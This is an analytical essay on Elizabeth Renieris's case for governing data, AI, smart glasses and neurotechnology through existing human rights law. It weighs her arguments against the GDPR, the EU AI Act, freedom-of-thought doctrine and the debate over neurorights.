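# Elizabeth Renieris on human rights law as the framework for governing AI

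## Renieris's argument for returning to human rights

Elizabeth M. Renieris is a lawyer and author who works on data protection, digital identity and artificial intelligence. She argues that governments should regulate new technologies through the human rights people already hold, and that fifty years of lawmaking about data have drawn attention away from those rights. She makes this case most fully in her book *Beyond Data* (2023).

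Renieris had worked as a privacy and data protection lawyer for about fifteen years when the book came out. In Singularity's *How Data Distracts Us From Human Rights*, a podcast interview from early 2023, she traces the book back to college, where her classmate Mark Zuckerberg copied photographs of women from the websites of student houses and had visitors rank the women by attractiveness. She remembers "indignity and injustice", and says that the legal terms she later learned for such cases did not describe what had happened. A rule against copying photographs would have covered only part of the harm, because the humiliation came from the ranking.

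She was the founding director of a technology ethics lab that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM, according to *Elizabeth M. Renieris*, Stanford Digital Civil Society Lab's profile from her 2021 fellowship. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI made her a senior research associate the same year. She still held that post in 2026, according to the institute's January list of *Research Associates* and a biography for the festival SXSW London, online in May. The biography also lists her consultancy, HACKYLAWYER, and a role as the first expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub. The author's note to *Is the Metaverse a Global Panopticon?*, a July 2023 excerpt from the book, lists her as a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that has published her essays. The 2026 biography doesn't mention CIGI, so the fellowship may have ended.

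### The law she wants to go back to

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) on December 10, 1948. Because it is not a treaty, it does not bind states by itself, although lawyers treat some of its contents as customary law, meaning rules that bind every state through long practice. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966 turned many of the UDHR's rights into treaty obligations. The more than 170 states that have joined must respect and "ensure" the listed rights of everyone under their jurisdiction. This includes protecting people from private companies, though the covenant puts no direct duty on the companies. A companion treaty from the same year covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as health, education and a share in the benefits of science.

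Four subjects matter most for Renieris's argument.

| Subject | UDHR | ICCPR | What the articles protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Article 12 | Article 17 | Freedom from arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence |
| Thought | Article 18 | Article 18 | Freedom to hold thoughts and beliefs; states may restrict only their outward practice |
| Equality | Articles 2 and 7 | Articles 2 and 26 | Equal protection of the law, without discrimination |
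| Remedy | Article 8 | Article 2(3) | An effective remedy when someone violates a right |

Article 12 of the declaration prohibits only "arbitrary" interference, so a state can justify some interference. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, calls the article "unequivocal", which slightly overstates it. Courts and UN bodies use a proportionality test to decide whether an interference is justified. If police want to run live face recognition in a railway station, for example, they need a legal basis, meaning a public law that authorizes the practice and sets its limits, and a legitimate aim, such as finding people wanted for violent crimes. The measure must also be necessary, so it fails if officers with photographs of the suspects would do as well. Its benefit must outweigh the harm to the thousands of passengers whose faces the system scans. If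 the measure fails any of these requirements, the interference is a violation.

Article 19(3) of the covenant spells out much of this for free expression. Restrictions must be "provided by law" and necessary for one of a few named purposes. Article 17, on privacy, has no such clause, but the Human Rights Committee, the body of eighteen experts that interprets the covenant, read the requirement into the article's ban on "arbitrary" interference. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about a Tasmanian law that made gay sex a crime, the committee held that any interference with privacy must be proportional to its aim and necessary in the circumstances. Under freedom of thought, states may restrict how people act on a belief, but nothing can justify an intrusion into the belief itself, so no proportionality test applies to it.

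### From the private sphere to the database

In *Beyond Data*, Renieris begins with what privacy meant before computers. National constitutions, and then the UDHR, drew boundaries around a person's body, home, family and letters. Two world wars had made censuses, national registration and conscription lists ordinary in much of the West, and the Nazis' racial persecution had shown what a state could do to the people on its lists. In her account, the boundaries existed to shelter people from discrimination and harassment, to make their other freedoms usable, and to protect the liberty and autonomy that a democracy needs. Crossing them generally took a physical act, such as opening a letter or entering a house.

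Computers removed that need, and from the 1970s legislatures responded with laws about records, covering who could collect information about a person, for what purpose, and what the person could do about it. Renieris calls this the "ICT turn", after information and communications technology. She accepts that data protection derives from the human right to privacy, but considers it much narrower. In the Singularity interview she connects the turn with personal computers entering the home, which does not quite fit the earliest laws. The German state of Hesse legislated in 1970 and Sweden in 1973, when computers were still mainframes in government offices and large firms. Anna Su's *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, a review of the book, describes the early laws as a response to government databases, which seems more accurate.

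A more serious problem with the history is that much of the breadth Renieris finds in the original right to privacy came later, from courts and UN bodies, in the same decades that produced data protection. Constitutions before 1948 mostly protected particular things, such as the home and the post, and seldom mentioned privacy by name. The legal scholar André Dao goes further in *A Historiography of Amnesia* (2024), describing her return to human rights as a turn to a "nostalgic fantasy" of a past without history or politics, one that obscures a large body of scholarship critical of human rights. Renieris seems not to have replied in print. Dao's criticism is a good reason to doubt that human rights offer a neutral framework that everyone already accepts. It does less to weaken the claim on which most of her case rests, that rules about records miss harms that have little to do with records.

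She next argues that those rules presuppose the conditions of the 1970s, when a known organization collected information for a stated purpose and kept it in a database with clear boundaries. Someone who received a notice could, at least in principle, understand the arrangement and agree to it or refuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, still relies heavily on notices, stated purposes and individuals' rights to see, correct, erase and transfer their data.

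Renieris thinks sensors and machine learning have broken this model. A passer-by recorded by a stranger's smart glasses has no relationship with the manufacturer and no chance to refuse. A machine learning system can infer facts that nobody supplied. By her account, data passes through so many hands that few companies can map what they hold. She calls individual control under these conditions "pure fantasy". She told Singularity that even she, a privacy professional, struggles to keep the right settings on every device and has no proof that the settings work.

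"Pure fantasy" is too strong for some settings. A patient who wants her hospital file knows whom to ask, and a right of access helps her. The phrase fits much better where data collection is ambient, which is true of more of life now than when the laws took shape.

### How a company can comply and still do harm

If the law mainly asks companies to keep data secure and confidential, they can meet it with engineering. Renieris is especially critical of privacy-enhancing technologies, a family of methods for using data while exposing less of it. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on data that stays encrypted. On-device machine learning keeps raw data on the user's phone. Differential privacy adds calculated noise to results, and it comes with an exact guarantee. A randomized procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record,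 and for any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, someone looking at the output can hardly tell whether a particular person was in the data, which protects that person against exposure. But the formula has no term for how the output is used. Even under a strong guarantee of this kind, a company could learn which messages get recently bereaved people to spend money, and then send those messages.

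This is what Renieris means by her chapter title's description of privacy as "the handmaiden". Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends* (2021) quotes her conceding that the tools reduce some risks of legitimate data use, but warning that overreliance on them would put privacy in the service of "surveillance and technological overreach". Her example that year was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace the cookies that track people across websites. In one early version, the browser sorted users into groups with similar browsing histories and showed advertisers only the group. "Google is not ending tracking; it's pivoting to more opaque methods," she wrote, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *What Google's Privacy Sandbox Means for Internet Governance* (2021). Google later kept the cookies and in 2025 retired most of the project.

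Other scholars have since reached a similar view through a different argument. *No Cookies For You!* (2025), a law review article, examines three principles behind such techniques at large technology firms: keep personal data from third parties, use inferences while minimizing raw data, and never let data leave the device. It assumes for the sake of argument that the techniques work, but objects that a firm can satisfy all three principles while the behavior that violates privacy continues.

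Renieris also argues that defining privacy as keeping data away from outsiders gives the largest firms a respectable reason to move more activity into their own systems and shut out rivals. France's competition authority later reached a somewhat similar finding when it fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how the company made other firms' apps ask permission to track users. The authority held that Apple's method was neither necessary for protecting data nor proportionate to that aim, though it did not fault the aim itself.

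Synthetic data is her clearest example of how companies can avoid a rule. These are artificial records that a model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. A lender might want to find out which customers accept expensive credit when they are under stress. If it collected their records for another purpose, the GDPR restricts this new use. But the lender could train a generator on the records, produce a million fictional customers with the same statistical patterns, and train its targeting model on those. It would then learn what it wanted to know from a training set that the GDPR does not cover, provided nobody could trace a fictional record to a real customer.

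The route is narrower than Renieris's brief account of it suggests. Training the generator uses real records, so the GDPR covers that step. It applies again when the lender scores an actual applicant, and synthetic records that reveal real customers remain personal data. A determined regulator could intervene at training or at scoring, but the rules that apply there do not directly address whether a lender should be allowed to exploit people under stress, which is the question Renieris wants the law to start from.

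### The whole list of rights, for everyone, whatever the technology

Renieris's alternative has three parts. One is to use the whole list of rights. She thinks technology policy has reduced more than thirty human rights to two, privacy and free expression, which then appear to conflict because both concern the flow of information. Systems that run on data also discriminate, exclude people and discourage them from protesting. She told Singularity that governments should have judged Covid tracing apps and vaccination passports against the full range of rights, including freedom of assembly and the economic and social rights that she says hardly ever come up.

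Renieris also argues that protection under data protection law depends on the kind of information involved, while human rights belong to people because they are human. A person who suffers discrimination therefore has a human rights claim even if the system that caused it held no record with their name on it. She predicts that as digital and physical life merge "there will be no such thing as digital or data rights, only rights".

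Renieris also favors human rights law because it is neutral between technologies. If software rejects job applicants because of their race, she wants courts to apply the same discrimination law that would cover a human recruiter. She cites New York City's separate law for automated hiring tools as an example of the wrong response. She argues that companies often ask for new rules because doing so postpones compliance with the old ones.

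Her technology neutrality has limits. In the same interview she supports safety standards that apply before a product reaches the market, and even outright bans on some technologies, which are hardly technology-neutral. In *Product Safety as a Human Right* (2023), a response to the book, Lisa LeVasseur highlights its call for limits on what "cannot or should not be turned into data at all". Renieris reconciles these measures with neutrality by thinking of law in layers. Constitutions and human rights sit at the bottom and should rarely change. Statutes come next, followed by detailed rules and policies, where lawmakers can respond to a particular device. She objects to detailed rules that have no foundation in the bottom layer. That is reasonable, but most human rights lawyers would agree, so her program is less distinctive than it first sounds.

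Dignity and autonomy play a different role in this scheme from the rights themselves. Dignity is the equal worth of every person, and Article 1 of the UDHR makes it the starting point for the rest of the declaration. Autonomy, a person's capacity to form and act on their own choices, has no article of its own. Renieris names both among the "values that often underlie concerns about privacy". Someone manipulated by their device cannot bring a claim under the covenant for lost autonomy as such. They must invoke a listed right, perhaps privacy under Article 17. The values then help a court decide how serious the interference is and how much weight to give the other side's reasons.

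Renieris calls freedom of thought, a listed right, badly underused. The right a claimant can invoke affects whether a state has a defense. A state can try to defend covert manipulation by a headset with the proportionality test if it counts as an interference with privacy, but has no defense if it counts as an intrusion into thought.

### How far the contrast with data protection holds

Renieris's account depends on a contrast between law that protects data and law that protects people. European data protection law complicates that contrast because its stated aim is also to protect people. Under Article 1, the GDPR protects the "fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists data protection as a separate right in Article 8, after the right to private life in Article 7. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice relied on both articles in *Digital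 Rights Ireland* to strike down a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's call and location records. The court applied a proportionality test, much as a human rights court would have.

The GDPR also covers more than confidentiality. Companies planning risky data processing must assess the risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and guidance that European regulators adopted in 2017 says these include not only privacy but also free speech, freedom of thought and freedom from discrimination. LeVasseur raises the objection more generally, asking whether turning human rights into enforceable rules is simply what law has always done.

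Renieris concedes much of this. She wants to return to the original rights-based conception of both privacy and data protection, so she is not claiming that data law began without rights. Su quotes a 1975 definition by Frits Hondius, an early scholar of the field, that puts the rights, freedoms and interests of individuals first and the security of stored information second. Renieris argues that practice reversed this order. The wording of EU law gives her some support. The 1995 directive singled out people's "right to privacy", while the GDPR, which replaced it, singles out their "right to the protection of personal data".

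So the contrast is weak as a claim about foundations but stronger as a claim about practice. A defender of the GDPR could answer that problems in practice call for enforcing the broad clauses it already contains. That would deal with many of Renieris's examples, probably including the lender's scoring of real applicants, but not all of them, because the regulation applies only when a person is identifiable. A screen in a shop might detect the mood of whoever stands in front of it, adjust its sales pitch and store no data. The GDPR would cover that screen only if someone could identify the shopper, but the screen could manipulate her either way.

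## Immersive environments and technologies that read the mind

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, in which a device replaces or overlays what a person sees and hears. A headset puts the screen and sensors on the wearer's face, so she can't walk away from them as a shopper can from a screen that reads her mood. In *Beyond Data*, Renieris uses XR as an example of a privacy problem that is both personal and collective, since the device has to measure the wearer, the room and anyone else in it.

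### What headsets and glasses record

To make a virtual cup stand on a real table, a headset must track the table, the wearer's head and often her eyes. Renieris writes that such devices tend to capture data such as the wearer's voice and vocal tone, iris, pupil movements and gaze, gait and location. Cameras and microphones that stay on also build live models of the surroundings and pick up background sound.

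Gaze probably reveals the most. The device controls what the wearer sees, so its maker can match each image with her body's reaction to it. The lawyer Brittan Heller named this kind of information "biometric psychography" in 2020. Mavinkurve and Lévesque (2024), in *New Technologies Challenge Freedom of Thought*, give the example of pupils that dilate when people see something they like. Pupils also widen in dim light and during mental effort, so the guess can be wrong, but the wearer can't easily suppress the signal. The GDPR protects such records less than one might expect, because biometric data falls into its strictest category only if a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. A headset maker usually knows who the wearer is already and uses the data to learn what she likes.

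Unlike the wearer, bystanders have not chosen to use the device. Renieris points out that their faces, movements and conversations are recorded too, and that face or voice recognition could then identify them without their knowledge. She wrote in 2023 that few laws dealt with this. Camera glasses were still a niche product then, but Collins (2026) writes in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* that Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Collins also describes how two Harvard students in 2024 used a pair, a face search engine and public databases to find strangers' names, workplaces and home addresses.

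In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put a complete but dormant face recognition system into the phone app for its glasses. Meta called the feature exploratory and removed the code a day later, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026).

Renieris thinks XR poses risks well beyond recording. Because these devices exist to alter or extend reality, she calls them "inherently powerful tools for manipulation and discrimination". A device could steer wearers into choices against their own interests without their noticing. Two people on the same street might see different versions of it depending on their race, gender or income, or on which device they could afford. For example, only one of them might see signs for vacant apartments.

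The word "inherently" goes too far. An arrow on the pavement that points to the station alters what the wearer sees without manipulating anyone. Captions for a deaf visitor treat people differently, but equality law allows differences in treatment that rest on reasonable and objective criteria. Renieris also gives no example in her published excerpt of a product that does what she fears. Most of the glasses sold so far could do little of it, because they have cameras, microphones and speakers but no display. So far, her warning about bystanders has held up better than her warning about divided realities.

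### A stranger in a café

Suppose a man in a café in Lyon uses his AI glasses to film the woman at the next table, without her noticing, and asks the assistant what she is reading. Meta's glasses blink a small white light while recording, but *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that 61% of adults in a survey by the German campaign group HateAid did not recognize it as a recording signal.

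The first question in data protection law is who is responsible for the recording. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in October in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). The GDPR doesn't apply to the man if he shows the video only to his family or a friend. If he posts it on a public account, he takes on all the regulation's duties, including informing her. The company behind the assistant has duties either way, because it analyzes an image in which she appears, and it cannot rely on him to inform her.

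These rules give the woman claims against an identifiable company, which human rights law does not do directly. But she can use them only if she finds out about the footage. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the woman would then have to walk up to the man and ask him to delete it. Her position may also weaken. EU member states agreed in October 2026 to back changes to the GDPR that would explicitly let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when they train AI on personal data. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the member states' text drops it, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection.

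The right to privacy in Article 17 of the ICCPR raises the question of whether the state has done enough to protect a person. The European Court of Human Rights has enforced a similar duty under its own convention. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man hid a camera in a bathroom to film his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter. Her mother burned the film, so no data remained to protect, but the court still found a violation because Swedish law gave the girl no remedy against him. The case supports Renieris's claim that human rights law can address a harm even after the data is gone.

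A café is a harder case than a bathroom because the woman has chosen to be seen, the man has a right to gather information, and a blind customer may need the same glasses to read the menu. A proportionality test might well allow the glasses but forbid face recognition on them, or require a signal that nobody could miss. The EDPB has suggested bright lights, sounds or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*.

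Under the right to equality, it also matters who is filmed, an issue that data protection law barely addresses. Campaigners have drawn attention to men who use the glasses to film women secretly. If women are the usual targets, a state that leaves bystanders unprotected may be failing to give women equal protection.

The right to freedom of thought adds little while the glasses only record. The EDPB expects people who fear hidden cameras to "suppress spontaneity". That is a real loss, but the thoughts of the woman being recorded remain her own. Her freedom-of-thought claim would be stronger if software used her face to estimate how she votes.

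These rights don't settle whether shops may sell the glasses. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on November 26, 2026 to halt sales of Meta's model, and they expect a ruling by December 24. A week earlier, the Dutch privacy regulator advised consumers to hold off on buying AI camera glasses for general use. Both steps put less of the burden on the person being filmed, as Renieris thinks the law should.

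### Reading feelings and brains

Emotion recognition software infers feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals, often poorly. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not. In *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues that inaccuracy is no defense. An employer who punishes a worker for a feeling that software wrongly attributed to her is still punishing her for what he believes is in her mind.

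Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This is a new rule for a particular technology, although legislators justified it with old rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. Elsewhere the act classes the software as high-risk and requires its users to inform the people exposed to it. A shop could therefore still use a mood-reading screen if it met the conditions. The act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, which it treats as a kind of personal data, so a screen that cannot identify anyone may fall outside the definition.

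Mavinkurve and Lévesque describe a Beijing office, run by a Canon subsidiary, where employees had to smile at a camera to get in. A similar system in Europe might escape the ban, because the act's preamble excludes software that detects a smile without inferring an emotion from it. Employees would still have to act happy to get to their desks. The example illustrates Renieris's complaint about technology-specific rules well. A broader argument could start from the economic right to just conditions of work.

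Neurotechnology records or alters activity in the nervous system. Some headsets pick up electrical signals through the scalp, hospital scanners track blood flow in the brain, and surgeons can implant electrodes. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas used a scanner and an AI language model to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report by Alegre and the think tank's managing director Aaron Shull, counts this work among the clearest threats to private thought, but notes that the decoder could not produce exact transcripts. Each volunteer had spent about sixteen hours in the scanner to train the decoder, and could defeat it by thinking of something else. By 2025, two of the researchers had cut the training to about an hour for a new person. People are still protected because the decoder needs their cooperation, but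 lawmakers can hardly assume that it always will.

### Why freedom of thought is absolute

Human rights lawyers call the inner sphere of thought and belief the *forum internum*. The Human Rights Committee confirmed its absolute protection in General Comment 22 (1993), and added that nobody may compel a person to reveal her thoughts. Alegre says the protection is absolute because our inner lives make us human. Another, more practical reason is that an unexpressed thought harms nobody else, so the state has no competing interest to weigh against protecting it.

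CIGI's report goes further and describes the right as *jus cogens*, one of a small class of rules that no treaty can override. That seems too strong. Article 4 of the covenant forbids states from suspending freedom of thought even in an emergency, but the UN's International Law Commission left it off its non-exhaustive 2022 list of *jus cogens* rules, which includes the bans on torture and slavery.

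Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, devoted a 2021 report to the right. He proposed that it has four elements:

- People need not disclose their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts.
- Nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts.
- States should foster an environment in which people can think freely.

CIGI's report uses a three-element version from the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen, which omits the duty to foster free thinking. That duty requires a state to do more than leave people alone. It would be relevant to schools and the press, and perhaps to a market in which a few companies decide what millions of wearers see.

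CIGI's report doesn't list Renieris as an author. In her interview with Singularity, she mentions a friend in Britain, probably Alegre, who writes about freedom of thought. She says people took the right for granted because interfering with thought was largely impossible.

### Where influence becomes manipulation

The scope of an absolute right depends on what counts as an intrusion. Parents, teachers, novelists and advertisers all change what people think, and a right that prohibited this would prohibit education. Shaheed suggested judging each practice in context by asking whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, and whether the influencer holds much more power. He also listed harm as a factor, but noted disagreement over whether manipulation requires it.

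Smart glasses could detect that the wearer has glanced three times at the cakes in a café and quietly tell her that the chocolate one is popular, much as a good waiter would. If a betting company paid for this function, the glasses could detect over a year that she bets when she is tired and alone, and make her an offer at those moments. She would have accepted the terms when she set up the glasses, but would have no idea why the offers arrived when they did.

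The whisper about the cake is almost certainly legitimate influence. The betting offer is a strong candidate for manipulation under Shaheed's criteria, and an even stronger one under the extra factors CIGI's report proposes. These include how long the exposure lasts, whether the practice targets a known weakness or bypasses reason, and whether the person can in practice say no. Much ordinary advertising falls between these two examples.

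Weighing these factors looks much like the balancing that an absolute right is supposed to exclude. But a court does this weighing earlier, when it decides whether an intrusion has happened, and once it finds one, no good purpose can excuse it. Knowing this, judges may set the threshold for an intrusion very high, and freedom of thought could then protect people from far less than Renieris hopes.

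Consent causes a related difficulty. Alegre and Shull accept that free and informed consent can mean there was no interference, as when a patient agrees to a brain implant. They also hold that nobody can sell an absolute right. Both positions seem right for the clear cases, but they don't settle the case of a worker who "agrees" to a brain-reading headset because her employer prefers staff who wear one.

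Courts have given little guidance on freedom of thought. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let political parties collect citizens' political opinions from the web. The judges recognized that freedom of thought was relevant but decided the case mainly on the law's lack of safeguards for personal data. Alegre and Shull therefore want the Human Rights Committee to write a new general comment with a legal test.

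The EU's AI Act already contains something like a test. It bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior, and its preamble mentions virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces. But the ban applies only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The betting offer might meet that condition, but a device that quietly shifted its wearer's political views might not. Shaheed's approach would cover the device more easily.

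### Old rights or new ones

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in 2017, according to *In a neuro-techno future, human rights laws will need to be revisited* (2017). These rights are cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of identity from outside alteration. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste leads a campaign for a somewhat different list of "neurorights", which adds fair access to mental enhancement and protection from biased algorithms.

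The legal scholar Nita Farahany prefers a single right to cognitive liberty. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2023), she defined it as "self-determination over our brains and mental experiences", including a right to change one's own brain. She also said that the new right would direct lawmakers to update existing rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, so her position is closer to that of her opponents than the term "cognitive liberty" suggests.

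Supporters of new protections have a good argument that privacy rights offer too little protection. Some US states, including California and Colorado, have classed brain data as sensitive information, but Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* objects that privacy is a relative right, which governments can override for good enough reasons. Some interventions also fit awkwardly under freedom of thought. If an implant made a patient more reckless without giving her any particular belief, "psychological continuity" would describe her complaint better than "thought".

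Alegre replies that the fears behind neurorights concern limits on inner freedom, which human rights law already protects absolutely, so "there is no need for new rights". Creating them could even weaken protection. If states adopted a right to mental privacy that courts could balance against other interests, a government might argue that this weaker right governed brain data. The reckless patient also has an existing right, since the European Court of Human Rights treats psychological integrity as part of private life. On balance, Alegre has the stronger legal argument, but she concedes that no authority has yet spelled out what existing protection means for these technologies. Advocates of neurorights therefore still have a reasonable political argument, because a named right is easier to campaign for than a new reading of Article 18.

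Not all opponents of new rights share Renieris's view of data law. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* rejects novel rights because it considers mental integrity and cognitive liberty to be privileges in the sense of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A privilege leaves a person free to do something but, unlike a claim, puts no duty on anyone else. The article recommends careful use of data protection law, because the risks to the mind arise through data. Renieris would mostly agree with rejecting new rights but would accept hardly any of the recommendation on data protection law.

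Accounts differ on whether Renieris supports new human rights. Su places *Beyond Data* in a literature that "argues for new human rights" and reads its proposal as possibly including "the creation of entirely new rights". Renieris's summary of the book relies on existing rights, and the publisher describes her argument in terms of "a more expansive interpretation" of human rights. Her interview with Singularity mostly resolves the conflict. Asked about regulation in general, she brought up the debate over new rights for the brain. She said that lawmakers sometimes need new laws and may have to reinterpret old rights, but should use what they have before adding more, since overlapping laws can work against each other and leave people less protected. So she gives existing rights priority without ruling out new ones. Su is right that Renieris is open to new rights, but in her review she doesn't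 name any new right of the mind that the book proposes.

### What courts and international bodies have chosen

Chile has gone furthest toward a new right. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the change, later sued the US company Emotiv over a headset that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv kept his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid license. On August 9, 2023, the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

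The judges relied on the constitution's older guarantees of psychological integrity and privacy, and read them together with the new sentence about the brain. The amendment may have encouraged them, but the ruling is weak evidence that the older rights would have failed without it. Deletion is also a standard remedy in data protection law, so the best-known court victory for neurorights gave Girardi roughly what a European could get under the GDPR.

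UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology on November 5, 2025, and it took effect a week later, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025). The recommendation advises against non-therapeutic use on children and warns about employers who monitor workers' brains. It creates no new human right and doesn't bind states. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) quotes its German counterpart as saying that member states must now turn the provisions into national policy.

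The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, has taken the position closest to Renieris's. In *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, the council asked its advisory committee for guidelines on "applying the existing human rights framework" to the design, testing and use of neurotechnology.

The council continued that approach in 2026. In *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, Heilprin (2026) describes how it asked governments in March for material on the risks of neurotechnology in the administration of justice, for a report by the UN Secretary-General. Heilprin found that delegates in the early debates discussed how established principles apply and did not propose entirely new legal regimes. The guidelines are due at the council's 64th session, which should fall in early 2027.

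## AI systems and the CIGI essays

Renieris's essays for CIGI discuss law much less than *Beyond Data* does. In her 2023 essay on AI and work, reprinted in The Walrus as *Claims That AI Productivity Will Save Us Are Neither New, nor True*, she attacks the idea that future productivity gains justify "a lenient approach" to governing AI.

Renieris quotes large forecasts of productivity gains from AI. ARK Invest, an investment firm, predicted that AI software could make the average knowledge worker nearly 140% more productive within eight years, a gain of about $50,000 per worker and $56 trillion worldwide. The consulting firm Accenture expected gains of up to 40% by 2035. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talked about time saved on chores such as email.

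### Productivity as a reason for leniency

Renieris writes that "the AI productivity narrative is a lie" and draws on history to support this. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his grandchildren would work fifteen hours a week. She cites the sociologist Juliet Schor's finding that washing machines and vacuum cleaners did not reduce women's housework, because standards of cleanliness rose with them. Laptops and smartphones let people work anywhere, and work then spread into the rest of their lives. She predicts that AI will raise expectations in the same way and create new chores, such as managing the chatbots, and that only people with money or power will be able to refuse.

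The historical evidence on housework is more mixed. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of prime working age did about 18 fewer hours of housework a week in 2005 than in 1900, while men did about 13 more. Average hours across the whole population rose slightly, which fits Renieris's point about rising standards. But the women whose burden Renieris describes did spend less time on housework, with most of the decline coming after 1965.

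Her essay also conflates two claims, that the gains may never come and that they will not free ordinary people if they do. For the second, she quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote that technology frees people from work only if their boss, the government or the economic system allows it.

Three years later, it was still uncertain whether large gains would come. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that generative AI could spread quickly because it takes little money or skill to use. But it adds that general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to reshape economies, and that adoption does not guarantee productivity growth. This supports Renieris's caution about the forecasts she quotes, but not calling the productivity narrative "a lie", since slow early results would fit this history even if large gains come later.

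Renieris's second claim could still hold even if the large gains do arrive, because the size of the gains doesn't determine who gets them. She wants policy to protect "meaningful autonomy" and looks to social, political and economic systems to do so, but she names no right that a worker could invoke, though several exist. Article 23 of the UDHR covers just conditions of work, and Article 24 covers rest, leisure and reasonable limits on working hours. If an employer uses AI to double a warehouse worker's quota, those rights apply whether or not the warehouse makes more money.

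Courts applying the proportionality test weigh benefits against harms. But even large benefits cannot make up for a missing legal basis or justify a measure when a less intrusive one would have achieved the same result, so the argument against blanket leniency still holds.

However, large gains would strengthen the rights-based case for moving faster. If AI finds new medicines sooner, strict rules that delay them harm patients, who have a right to health and to a share in the benefits of science. Renieris does not address this harm in the essay.

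### Repair, audits and corporate values

Renieris is also suspicious of promises about the future in her other technology essays. In *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical*, Renieris (2022) criticizes the promoters of "Web3", a planned version of the internet built on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The investor Marc Andreessen had told critics to propose their own ideas of what to build. Renieris replies that there is "a time to build and a time to repair", and that new visions draw money and attention away from existing faults. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was already struggling with racist content and copyright theft, much like older platforms. She was already complaining that technology executives call for new laws while ignoring existing ones.

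Two of Renieris's essays from 2021 concern identity systems. She warned that vaccine passports were "just one example" of how the pandemic was speeding up digital identity infrastructure (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *What's Really at Stake with Vaccine Passports*, 2021). *Why a Little-Known Blockchain-Based Identity Project in Ethiopia Should Concern Us All* (Renieris, 2021) criticizes a plan to give five million Ethiopian secondary students digital IDs on the Cardano blockchain, with records that would follow them into working life. Holders of Cardano's currency could vote on changes to the network, but Ethiopians had no say unless they held it.

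Renieris has co-written a series on "responsible AI" with the consulting firm BCG for *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a magazine for executives. In the magazine's 2021 podcast *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*, a year before the first report in the series, she said that companies have no incentive to audit their algorithms and publish the results, so the law should require it. She said education is "not a substitute for regulation" and rejected the idea that regulators must wait until they fully understand a technology, noting that governments got dietary guidelines wrong and then revised them.

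The series is aimed more at managers. In a statement about the 2022 report, published by BCG (2022), Renieris urged companies to treat responsible AI as an expression of their "deeper corporate culture and values". A 2025 article in the series, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, is firmer, recommending binding regulation as a minimum, and independent watchdogs that can demand audits and investigate complaints. It reports that 73% of an expert panel agreed that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can be held accountable for how they develop their products.

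In 2026 the series turned to work, and nearly 80% of the panel agreed that responsible AI should address effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*. Bruno Bioni, the institute's director and a panelist, wanted the debate to cover the software that sets pay, allocates shifts and ranks workers, as well as job losses. He suggested that unions bargain for limits on surveillance and for consultation before an employer deploys AI. These measures would partly specify what "meaningful autonomy" means, a term Renieris left undefined in 2023.

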